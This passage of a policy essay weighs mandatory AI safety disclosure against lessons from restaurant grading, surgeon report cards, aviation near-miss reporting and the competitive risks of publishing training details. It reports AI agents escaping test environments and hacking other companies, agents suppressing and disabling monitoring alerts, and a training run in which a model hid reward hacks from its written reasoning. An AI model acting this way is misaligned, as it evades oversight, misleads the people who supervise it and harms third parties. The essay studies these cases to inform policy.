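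Both rules changed conduct by putting existing information where investors already looked. That information consisted of numbers that someone outside the company had recorded or verified, so requiring an AI developer to repeat its own description of its safety practices in its annual report would be a weaker measure.

### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. In January 1998 county inspectors began giving each restaurant they visited a card with a letter grade, and by the end of that year about 80% of restaurants were in cities that required them to display the card in the window.

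*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%, which suggests that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens rather than just more generous inspectors. Restaurants in cities where displaying the cards was optional improved almost as much, perhaps because they expected it to become compulsory.

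Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the hospital result and could not support it. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, just after the peak of a salmonella outbreak that had spread across Southern California, apparently from a single large egg ranch. As the outbreak subsided, illness fell throughout the region. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, reported salmonella cases fell from 20.3 per 100,000 people in 1997 to 11.0 in 1999. In Los Angeles they fell from 20.0 to 11.8. The difference-in-differences is

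(11.8 − 20.0) − (11.0 − 20.3) = +1.1

so Los Angeles did slightly worse than its neighbour.

Two counties are weak evidence, but Ho and colleagues found the same problem in the hospital data. The original method produced nearly the same "benefit" in the other Southern Californian counties as in Los Angeles, though none of them had changed its grading. The original model also assumed that food-related illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. When they used the rest of Southern California as the comparison group and allowed separate trends for the two kinds of illness, the estimated effect disappeared.

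In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant. But they had also noted, in a working-paper version, that hospital admissions are so few and erratic that the better methods could miss even a substantial benefit.

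The grades may have made people healthier, but the data don't show that they did. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue figures, so their findings don't weaken the evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the cards.

### When the published number improves

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of danger that the adjustment misses, and they can easily improve their rates by turning away patients who show them.

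*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states between 1987 and 1994. It measured illness by how much hospital care patients had needed in the previous year. By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, because hospitals and surgeons had picked healthier people to operate on. There was no such change among heart attack patients as a whole, whom hospitals can't easily refuse.

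Mandatory disclosure harmed sicker heart attack patients. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. Earlier researchers had looked only at patients who had the operation, found that fewer were dying, and concluded that care had improved dramatically. Dranove and colleagues found a similar drop in deaths in that group, but attributed it to which patients were chosen for the operation.

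They did find one benefit: more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. They also warned that their data covered only the first few years, so surgeons might have improved later. As a remedy, they suggested reporting on everyone with a particular illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation, since a hospital can't choose who has a heart attack.

The same idea would help with AI. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, and the developer chooses which models to deploy. A rule that covered every model above a certain capability level, including those the developer keeps for itself, would be harder to avoid.

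Since the late 1980s, the US Toxics Release Inventory has required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the reported totals fell substantially over the following years. But the law lets factories estimate their releases, so a factory can report less by changing its estimation method without polluting less. There are also no comparable national records from before the inventory began. Pollution probably did fall, since the reports gave environmental groups and regulators evidence they could use to press companies, but nobody can say confidently how much of the reported decline was real or how much of it publication caused. AI developers who choose their own tests could similarly report better results without making their models safer.

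### What disclosure needs in order to work

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines 18 disclosure policies to find out why some succeed and others fail. It describes a cycle that starts when a company publishes information. The people who use the information, such as customers, investors or neighbours, have to understand it and change what they do because of it. The company then has to notice the change and respond in a way that serves the law's purpose.

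A disclosure policy can change behaviour without achieving its goal. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels change what these shoppers buy but don't reduce heart disease. The surgeons' report cards failed in much the same way, except that the unhelpful response came from the surgeons whose results the states published.

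Fung and colleagues think that information works best when it reaches people as part of a decision they already make, such as through a hygiene grade in a restaurant window, because people don't have time to study every choice. *Digitizing Disclosure* supports this. When the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst ones reduced those intentions by another 9%, and restaurants with a warning became less likely to get a second one.

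Ho and colleagues criticised *Full Disclosure* for relying heavily on Los Angeles. The book's main example is weaker without the hospital result, but the later studies of mines and carbon fit its theory well, because investors already read financial reports.

### Applying this to safety frameworks

Outside inspectors grade restaurants' hygiene on a common scale, whereas an AI safety framework is a long document that the developer writes about itself, with its own thresholds. A reader therefore can't assume that "High" risk at OpenAI corresponds to any particular level at another company.

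Experts can read safety frameworks for everyone else, as Stelling and colleagues did when they scored them. But scoring a document is like grading a restaurant on its written cleaning policy without inspecting the kitchen. A published finding by an outside assessor with access to the company would be closer to a hygiene grade.

Even a good grading system might not transfer to AI. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005), Leslie warned that a similar report card for health insurers might not work, because customers want different things from an insurer and companies might work towards the grade even if it measured the wrong things. An AI developer could likewise try to raise its framework's score by adding sentences that earn points.

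Information about AI safety is also harder to act on. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C hygiene grade lowers her own risk of food poisoning, but a customer who gives up the best chatbot because its developer has a weak safety framework loses a useful tool and hardly changes her own risk from an AI catastrophe. The British carbon rule suggests that disclosure can work despite this, because the harm from emissions is also spread across the world and companies still cut them. But a company's emissions are a number that readers can follow from year to year, and a safety framework has no such number.

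An AI developer may also struggle to learn anything from its users' reactions. Mining companies could watch their share price in the days after reporting a particular danger, but an AI developer that loses customers can't easily tell whether they disliked its safety framework, its prices or its latest model.

Disclosure is harder to act on and to evaluate when disasters are rare. Mines have enough violations and injuries for investors to react to and economists to count. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and disclosure reduced that chance by 13%, as it did with mining injuries, the risk over ten years would fall from 9.6% to 8.4%. That reduction would be well worth having, but nobody could detect it by counting catastrophes. Reports of smaller failures would give people something to react to sooner, and would help most if the small failures had the same causes as the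 large ones.

The last obstacle is that a developer can answer criticism of its safety framework by rewording the framework, whereas a restaurant with a poor grade has to satisfy an inspector to get a better one.

### Applying it to training summaries

The European Union's training summaries are easier to compare, because every provider answers the same questions. Their most obvious users are copyright owners, who may need to decide whether to block a company's web crawler, ask for a licence or sue. The summaries help with blocking, since providers have to name their crawlers, but much less with licensing or suing, because they don't show whether the company took a particular work.

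Developers would notice lawsuits and blocked crawlers. They could respond by buying licences or leaving material out of the next training run, though removing its influence from a finished model is much harder. So the cycle could work for copyright if the summaries were more specific.

A summary that only lists data sources can't do much about catastrophic risk, because readers can learn little from it about whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. A summary that also covered the training run's computation and incidents would be more useful, mainly to people with the expertise to interpret it.

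### Who could act

Ordinary customers are therefore poorly placed to enforce AI safety. Large customers, such as banks and government departments, are better placed because they already review their suppliers and can refuse to sign a contract until the developer answers their questions. They will probably ask most about dangers to their own data and systems, so they may improve a developer's security without doing much to reduce the risk from biological weapons.

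Employees understand the documents better than almost anyone, and they regularly decide whether to stay. If the developer breaks a promise, they can object internally, report the breach or leave, and the developer would quickly notice if its best researchers left. But many own shares, which gives them a reason to keep quiet, and none of the studies above tested whether employees respond to disclosure.

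The evidence that people respond to disclosure is strongest for investors. Mine owners' share prices fell by an average of 0.41% after they reported an imminent danger, and the same fall would take about $4 billion off a company worth $1 trillion. Any AI developer that sells shares to the American public has to file the same kind of financial reports as listed mining companies, and legislators could require it to list its safety incidents in those reports.

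But AI investors might not react that way. The mining reports repeated the findings of government inspectors, who have no real equivalent in AI. The closest match is the reporting of critical safety incidents under SB 53, but developers report these to a state office, and the public later gets only anonymised totals. To copy the mining rule, legislators would have to make the incidents public under each company's name and define them so that developers had little room to decide what counted.

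Regulators and courts don't need a simple grade, because they have staff to read long documents and powers to demand more. Fung and colleagues distinguish disclosure, where companies have to interpret users' reactions, from conventional regulation, where the government tells them what to do. SB 53 combines the two, since a developer has to publish its rules and the attorney general can enforce them. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt if the law allows it. Courts usually get involved after something has gone wrong, and they need a promise precise enough for a judge to decide whether the developer broke it.

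## Whether developers investigate less when findings must be published

An AI developer that has to publish its test results could skip the tests most likely to go badly, much as surgeons in New York protected their published death rates by avoiding the sickest patients. The developer would then know less about its own model, while the public would get a reassuring document.

People who favour disclosure have raised this problem. In its June 2025 note on what companies should share, METR warned that developers might avoid discovering risks if they had to reveal them. *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and co-authors, argues for making nearly all research public but concedes that this could encourage "safety theater". A company that studies how its models misbehave may get results that make it look bad. Under total transparency it couldn't hide them, so it might choose more flattering research. *AI 2040*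 expects less of this under filtered transparency, because only auditors and other companies would see the results.

Their plan contains a partial remedy, though they don't present it as one. It would let the public experiment on the latest models, so outsiders could run tests that a company had skipped. SB 53 doesn't give outsiders this access.

### A cheap test with an expensive result

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. The company could repair the flaw for $5 million. If nobody finds it, there is a 10% chance of an accident that costs the company $300 million, an expected loss of $30 million. Finding the flaw is therefore worth $25 million to the company. If it can keep the result private, its expected gain from testing is

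0.2 × 25 − 1 = $4 million

and it runs the test. Now suppose that it must publish any serious flaw, and that publication costs it $100 million in lost customers and lawsuits. The expected gain becomes

0.2 × (25 − 100) − 1 = −$16 million

and a company that cares only about profit skips the test. In general, it tests only if

q(V − D) > c

where q is the chance of a bad finding, V is what the company gains by finding the flaw, D is the cost of publishing it and c is the cost of the test.

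These figures are invented, but the inequality helps show which tests a developer is most likely to skip. V is large when a flaw would annoy paying customers or let someone steal the company's secrets, so a developer has good reason to look for such flaws even if it must publish what it finds. V is smaller when the danger falls mostly on other people, as when a model helps a stranger build a weapon. A duty to publish would therefore discourage the tests the public needs most.

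### What would change the choice

The law could require the test, but in this example the expected penalty for skipping it would have to exceed $16 million, far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The company could also meet the requirement with a weaker test, so a duty to test works well only if someone competent can judge the test. If the weaker test cost the same but found the flaw only a quarter as often, the company's expected loss from testing would fall from $16 million to $4.75 million.

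SB 53 leaves developers much of the choice over which test results they must publish, because those results come from assessments under their own frameworks. A company afraid of a result could leave the test out of its framework and run it privately. It would still learn about any danger, which is better than not testing, but the public might not.

A law could also protect companies that report honestly by barring regulators from using a prompt, truthful report as evidence against the company that wrote it. Regulators could still act on evidence from other sources. For the test to be worthwhile here, this protection would have to cut the cost of publication from $100 million to less than $20 million. It could reduce the cost of lawsuits, but customers could still leave.

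Confidential reporting could reduce both costs. If telling a regulator about the flaw cost the company only $10 million, testing would again be profitable, with an expected gain of $2 million. Belfield notes that signatories of the Seoul commitments have already promised something similar. METR let developers exit its pilot silently, which made it safer for a company to let METR investigate but meant that the worst results might never have been published.

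A company has less reason to avoid a test if outsiders are likely to find the flaw anyway. If exposure by someone else would cost the company $200 million, it should test and publish when the chance of exposure is above 40%. Outsiders sometimes find what a developer has missed or kept quiet. Reuters reported that AI companies had disclosed some agent escapes only after independent researchers discovered them. New tests can also reveal unknown properties of old models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control its written reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

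American law currently does little to penalise developers for failing to investigate their models. According to a September explainer from CNA, a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour hasn't harmed consumers, exposed data or affected investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known security weaknesses, but a company that never ran the test has no known weakness to conceal. Senators are considering a "duty of care", under which officials could ask developers for evidence that they are taking precautions. That would help, because a developer that hadn't tested its models would struggle to provide such evidence.

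### The case against OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The legal consequences give other developers some idea of what D might be.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK.

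California uses OpenAI's published statements as evidence, including its assurances of strict control and, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. The warnings support the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

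In the state's complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta also cites two findings that OpenAI published about its own models, the Associated Press reported. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These citations are more troubling for honest reporting, because another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to write up such research.

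A state can use a company's published statements as evidence without first forcing the company to hand over its files. In a separate suit over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General bases allegations about OpenAI's public statements on "personal knowledge" and all other allegations only on "information and belief".

Silence probably wouldn't have protected OpenAI. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret alone. OpenAI itself told the state about the more than 80 losses of control, which NPR notes is more than the company had disclosed publicly. California also faults OpenAI for saying too little, accusing it of obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta blames the company's "lack of transparency" for the fact that nobody knows the full extent of the problem. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's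 *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that want more information from the company.

The suit could also make it riskier for developers not to investigate. According to NPR, OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, and inadequate monitoring is central to California's case. Developers will have a strong reason to monitor their agents more closely if the state wins mainly on that ground, but they will have a reason to write up less research if it wins mainly by using OpenAI's own research as evidence against the company.

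Other developers' experience doesn't settle whether having to publish findings discourages investigation. Anthropic has reported that Claude models hacked into three companies during tests, and Meta has said its systems also got into places they shouldn't have. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* mentions a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had escaped and hacked three companies. California has sued only OpenAI over such attacks, so admitting an incident doesn't always lead to a lawsuit. But the European Commission is reportedly preparing investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company can't easily predict whether admitting an incident would lead to a lawsuit, an investigation or neither.

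### Google's training run

In October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack, Google voluntarily described a mistake in one of its training runs. Developers can penalise reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In this run, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, so the model could avoid that penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning.

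The details appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a 217-page safety and security report, and Cheng quotes the main figures. Over the course of training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled:

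1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the model's thoughts. In that run, the model mentioned hacking roughly as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect could differ in a larger run.

Other developers can apply this by checking whether the system that scores their models has access to their reasoning, and by comparing what a model writes with what it does. A team that only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the example to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

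I see little security risk in publishing this. A competitor couldn't learn from the figures how to make a model more capable, and an attacker couldn't learn which words or actions would get past Google's monitors. Someone could in principle use the result to train a more secretive model on purpose, but the general danger was already well known. Zvi Mowshowitz calls it obvious in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and Google added a measurement and a comparison.

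The disclosure is good evidence that a developer will sometimes publish an embarrassing finding from training when no law requires it, but weaker evidence that it would publish findings that could seriously harm it. Google was describing a small experiment that no customer used, and the lesson supported a policy it already wanted other companies to adopt, so D in the inequality was low. An equally frank account of a flaw in a model with millions of users would be much stronger evidence that developers will publish damaging findings voluntarily.

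### Near misses in aviation

Aviation has long encouraged people to report mistakes that hurt nobody. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

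The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports the following year. Its analysts remove identifying details, then put a selection of reports into a public database. They can also warn the FAA and airlines about an urgent hazard without saying who reported it.

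The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns about a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it normally waives the penalty if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how often near misses happen, but they do show that many people will describe their own mistakes if doing so protects them.

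An AI version could collect reports of agents that got past one safeguard before another stopped them. California's system for critical safety incidents is partly similar, since the public will get only anonymised totals. But it covers few incidents in which nobody is hurt, and SB 53 does not waive penalties for a company that reports its own violation.

Anonymity would also be harder to achieve than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the details of an incident could easily identify one of them. The regulator might have to publish the lesson without describing the incident. A company's managers, unlike a pilot, can also decide that nobody will look for near misses. Letting engineers report directly, with the protection that pilots have, would partly solve this problem.

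Aviation's confidentiality does not cover accidents, which airlines must report, and investigators publish what they find. A similar rule for AI could keep an escape confidential if the developer contained it, but require publication once an agent had broken into someone else's system. Under that rule, OpenAI would still have had to tell the public about the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Signs of less testing

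So far, the visible changes are towards more reporting. Google's October report adds three assessments, covering the automation of AI research, loss of control and the model's alignment. Google said it expanded its reporting because faster progress required "greater transparency and accountability to the public". OpenAI published its unflattering findings in October and November while California was investigating it. It has also carried out a broader review of what its models did. It is too early to know whether the lawsuit will change that.

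Some evidence suggests that developers report results selectively. Mowshowitz found that Google compared Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always came out ahead. He also found scores he could not interpret, and a statement that red-team results (from people trying to make the model misbehave) "satisfied required launch thresholds". This could be ordinary marketing, which companies did long before any law made them publish safety results.

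Nobody has shown that a duty to publish has led an AI developer to test less, but outsiders can rarely tell when a company has decided not to run a test. They learned of OpenAI's inadequate monitoring of its agents only because the agents attacked another company. A duty to publish does give developers an incentive to test less, and the surgeons' response makes it plausible that some would, especially when nobody would blame them for skipping a test.

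## How much published detail helps competitors and attackers

Publication may also help competitors and attackers, who look for different information. A training recipe can be very useful to a competitor without helping someone who is trying to get past a filter.

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, sorted the main items by risk in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She thinks companies could disclose test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their precautions sufficient, and data on internal use without becoming less competitive, as long as they choose the right audience for each. She counts architectures, training recipes and full datasets as commercially sensitive. This is a sensible start, but "test results" could mean anything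 from a single score to the test questions themselves, and details that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when combined.

### Total computation

The public can use a training run's total computation to check whether a law such as SB 53 applies and to track how fast runs are growing. The research group Epoch AI collects estimates of this figure but has none for most recent closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private). Its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP) and xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) fall on opposite sides of SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and it labels both "speculative".

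On its own, the total mostly tells a competitor how much to spend. It gives away more in combination with other facts, because the computation for pretraining is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens therefore takes

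6 × (400 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

If the developer publishes C and D, anyone can divide and get N. A model also performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so a competitor that knows N can estimate what each answer costs the company and how far it could cut its prices. Vaguer figures give away less:

| What the developer publishes | What a competitor can work out about N |
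|---|---|
| C = 1.2 × 10^26 and D = 50 trillion | 400 billion |
| C between 1 and 3 × 10^26, and D = 50 trillion | About 330 billion to 1 trillion |
| C = 1.2 × 10^26, and D above 10 trillion | Below 2 trillion |
| C = 1.2 × 10^26 only | About 220 billion to 1 trillion, assuming 20 to 400 tokens per parameter |
| C between 1 and 3 × 10^26 only | About 200 billion to 1.6 trillion, on the same assumption |

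The assumption about tokens per parameter is based on industry practice. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" research put the most efficient ratio at about 20, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that developers have recently trained open-weight models on 20 times more data per parameter than that. A closed model could fall outside this range, but a competitor can still use the assumption to learn something about the number of parameters (N) when the developer doesn't disclose the number of training tokens (D).

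Post-training also makes the estimate less accurate. If the company in the example spent another 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning and published only the total, a competitor that knew D and applied the formula would estimate 600 billion parameters, which is 50% too high.

Publishing training compute as a range removes most of the commercial risk, and the public loses little information. "Between 1 and 3 × 10^26 operations" still shows that the run was large enough for SB 53 to apply. But the company has to check all its published figures together, because an exact parameter count in another document would defeat the purpose of the range.

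### Data sources

Copyright owners and people whose personal details may be in the data would learn the most from a list of sources. A competitor gains little from hearing that a company crawled well-known websites, because it can crawl them too. It would gain much more from knowing the exact mix of sources, or from seeing examples that the company paid experts to write. Thieves already want this kind of material. In April 2026, according to Toner, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American developers, and much of that data can probably be used to train advanced models.

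A complete list of small sources would be somewhat useful to an attacker who hoped to tamper with a future model's data. The European template avoids most of this risk by requiring developers to list only the most heavily crawled domains.

Delaying the release of a dataset helps protect commercial secrets, because datasets go out of date, but it doesn't protect privacy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* how companies such as AOL and Netflix published "anonymised" records of their customers' searches and viewing. Researchers then showed how to identify people in such data. Their work made organisations more careful, but nobody could take the records back. Someone's medical history will be just as private in five years as it is now, so publishing a summary is safer than releasing the full dataset after a delay.

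### Training methods

A description of the training method helps experts spot mistakes, such as Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning. It is also what competitors would most want, apart from the weights. Its value to them depends on how much of the difference between companies' models comes from methods rather than chips.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much developers' "secret sauce" contributed to the performance of 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with its training computation, release period and developer. If a company's models consistently scored higher than their computation and release date predicted, the researchers attributed the difference to secret sauce, which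 could include better data as well as better methods.

At the frontier, computation explained 80% to 90% of performance. The best model's computation grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the field raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Methods mattered much more among smaller models. Microsoft, the most efficient developer, used computation about 60 times as efficiently as small developers typically did. Methods may also matter more for particular skills. After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficient on a difficult maths test.

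A published training recipe would help a group that wants a small, cheap model with one strong skill more than it would help a competitor trying to take the lead without enough chips. Such groups deserve more attention than they usually get in arguments about the AI race, because they may include people no developer would accept as customers.

These results may not describe today's training recipes well. Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute as 6ND, or six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This leaves out reinforcement learning, and their data end before much of reinforcement learning's recent growth. A company with an excellent post-training method would now have an advantage that their study could only partly measure.

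### How fast competitors catch up without a recipe

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a new kind of model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained o1 and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Yet only about four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI.

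Nobody knows how much sooner R1 would have appeared if OpenAI had published the recipe. Competitors could already study o1's answers.

More recent estimates measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025, and its researchers put it at four months in May 2026. The gap in hacking and defending computers was six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, even unintentionally, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth.

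These figures measure how quickly capabilities spread, and methods may spread faster or slower. But closed developers rarely publish their training recipes, so the gap is roughly the lead that secrecy and extra chips give them together. A recipe published at a model's release might therefore save a good competitor a few months, but less than the whole gap, because the competitor would still have to get the chips and train the model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

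A few months could still matter, since the leader in Bostrom's hypothetical needed six to finish its safety controls. Repeated publication might also speed up the whole field. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) presents a mathematical model of innovation in which people who can see the best solution improve it in small steps, while those who can't must wait for rarer leaps. The model predicts that records fall faster when everyone can see the best solution, other things being equal. For AI this is only a prediction, but it fits the usual experience of open research.

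Publishing a training recipe a year late would make it much less useful to the strongest competitors, who would probably have found something as good by then. The delay would protect less against weaker groups, which might never have found the recipe themselves. A summary that names only the general type of training is safer against both, but outside experts would learn much less from it.

### Copying a model through its answers

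A competitor can also learn from a model without knowing how its developer made it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from the models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement"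 of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

Toner had given senators a more cautious assessment in April. She accepted that the evidence of distillation by Chinese companies was strong, and cited Anthropic's report that three of them had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. It can replace some stages of training, especially the creation of training data, but can't reproduce a whole model. Chinese researchers also have good ideas of their own, and spies and departing employees can carry American secrets abroad.

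Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In its story, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, an American official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies' wording doesn't settle which account is right, because a company could make distillation central to its strategy and still owe most of its progress to something else.

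Distillation requires access to a model but not a published summary, so shorter system cards would not help prevent it. The agencies therefore want American developers to detect suspicious use, change how their models respond to it and share intelligence about it.

A developer that published thousands of complete answers as safety evidence could be giving competitors useful training data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models. The few excerpts in a typical system card would be almost useless for this purpose.

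A secret recipe protects a company less if competitors can use distillation to learn the same skill from its model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, published recipes will become more valuable to companies that lose access to those answers.

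### Capability results and dangerous-capability tests

Customers and officials can use general capability scores to judge what a model is good for. Once the model is on sale, competitors can measure most of these scores themselves, so publishing them gives away little. Scores for an unreleased model are more sensitive, because they show competitors that a result is possible before they can test the model themselves. Rounded scores would still reveal this. A company can avoid revealing it early by withholding the scores until release, but then the public hears nothing about models the company keeps for its own use.

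Outsiders need enough detail about tests for dangerous capabilities to judge whether a reassuring result means anything. Suppose a company reports that its model completed 30% of the tasks in a biology test. If there were ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If there were 1,000, it runs from about 27% to 33%. The number of tasks therefore matters a great deal to an expert reader but is no use to an attacker. The same is true of the pass mark, the testers' qualifications and how long they spent trying to get the model to perform at its best.

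Some evaluation tasks contain dangerous information, and a detailed breakdown of scores might show an attacker where the model would be most useful. The company can report broad categories and let outside assessors examine the rest. Delaying publication of the dangerous tasks does little to reduce the risk, because instructions that could help someone make a weapon would still be dangerous later.

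Even harmless tasks lose their value as a test once developers can train on them. Hall and colleagues regard this as a real difference between AI and ordinary computer security. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. They know of no good parallel in security, where publishing how a system works doesn't usually make it less useful. Delay does help here, because a company can publish its old questions after it has written new ones, letting outsiders check the quality of the old test without spoiling the next one.

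### Safeguards

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested whether it helps an attacker to know that a model is defended. They used image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. The attacker practises on a stand-in model, then makes small changes to a picture so that the target classifier mislabels it. A classifier is "defended" if its developer has trained it to resist such changes.

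The researchers tried nine attacks across 181 models. On average, attacks worked better when the model attackers practised on and the target were both defended or both undefended. On a standard set of small pictures, defended classifiers mislabelled an average of 12.3% of the pictures without any attack. That average rose to 14.8% when attackers practised on an undefended model, and to 21.3% when they practised on a typical defended one.

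They then compared two games. In one, the attacker has to guess whether the target is defended. In the other, the defender announces it. For one attack on a collection of larger photographs called ImageNet, the classifiers' error rates were:

| Attacker's stand-in | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces a defended target, the attacker picks a defended stand-in and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender says nothing, it can do slightly better by sometimes leaving the target undefended. Its best choice is the probability q at which the attacker gains nothing by preferring one stand-in to the other:

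58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

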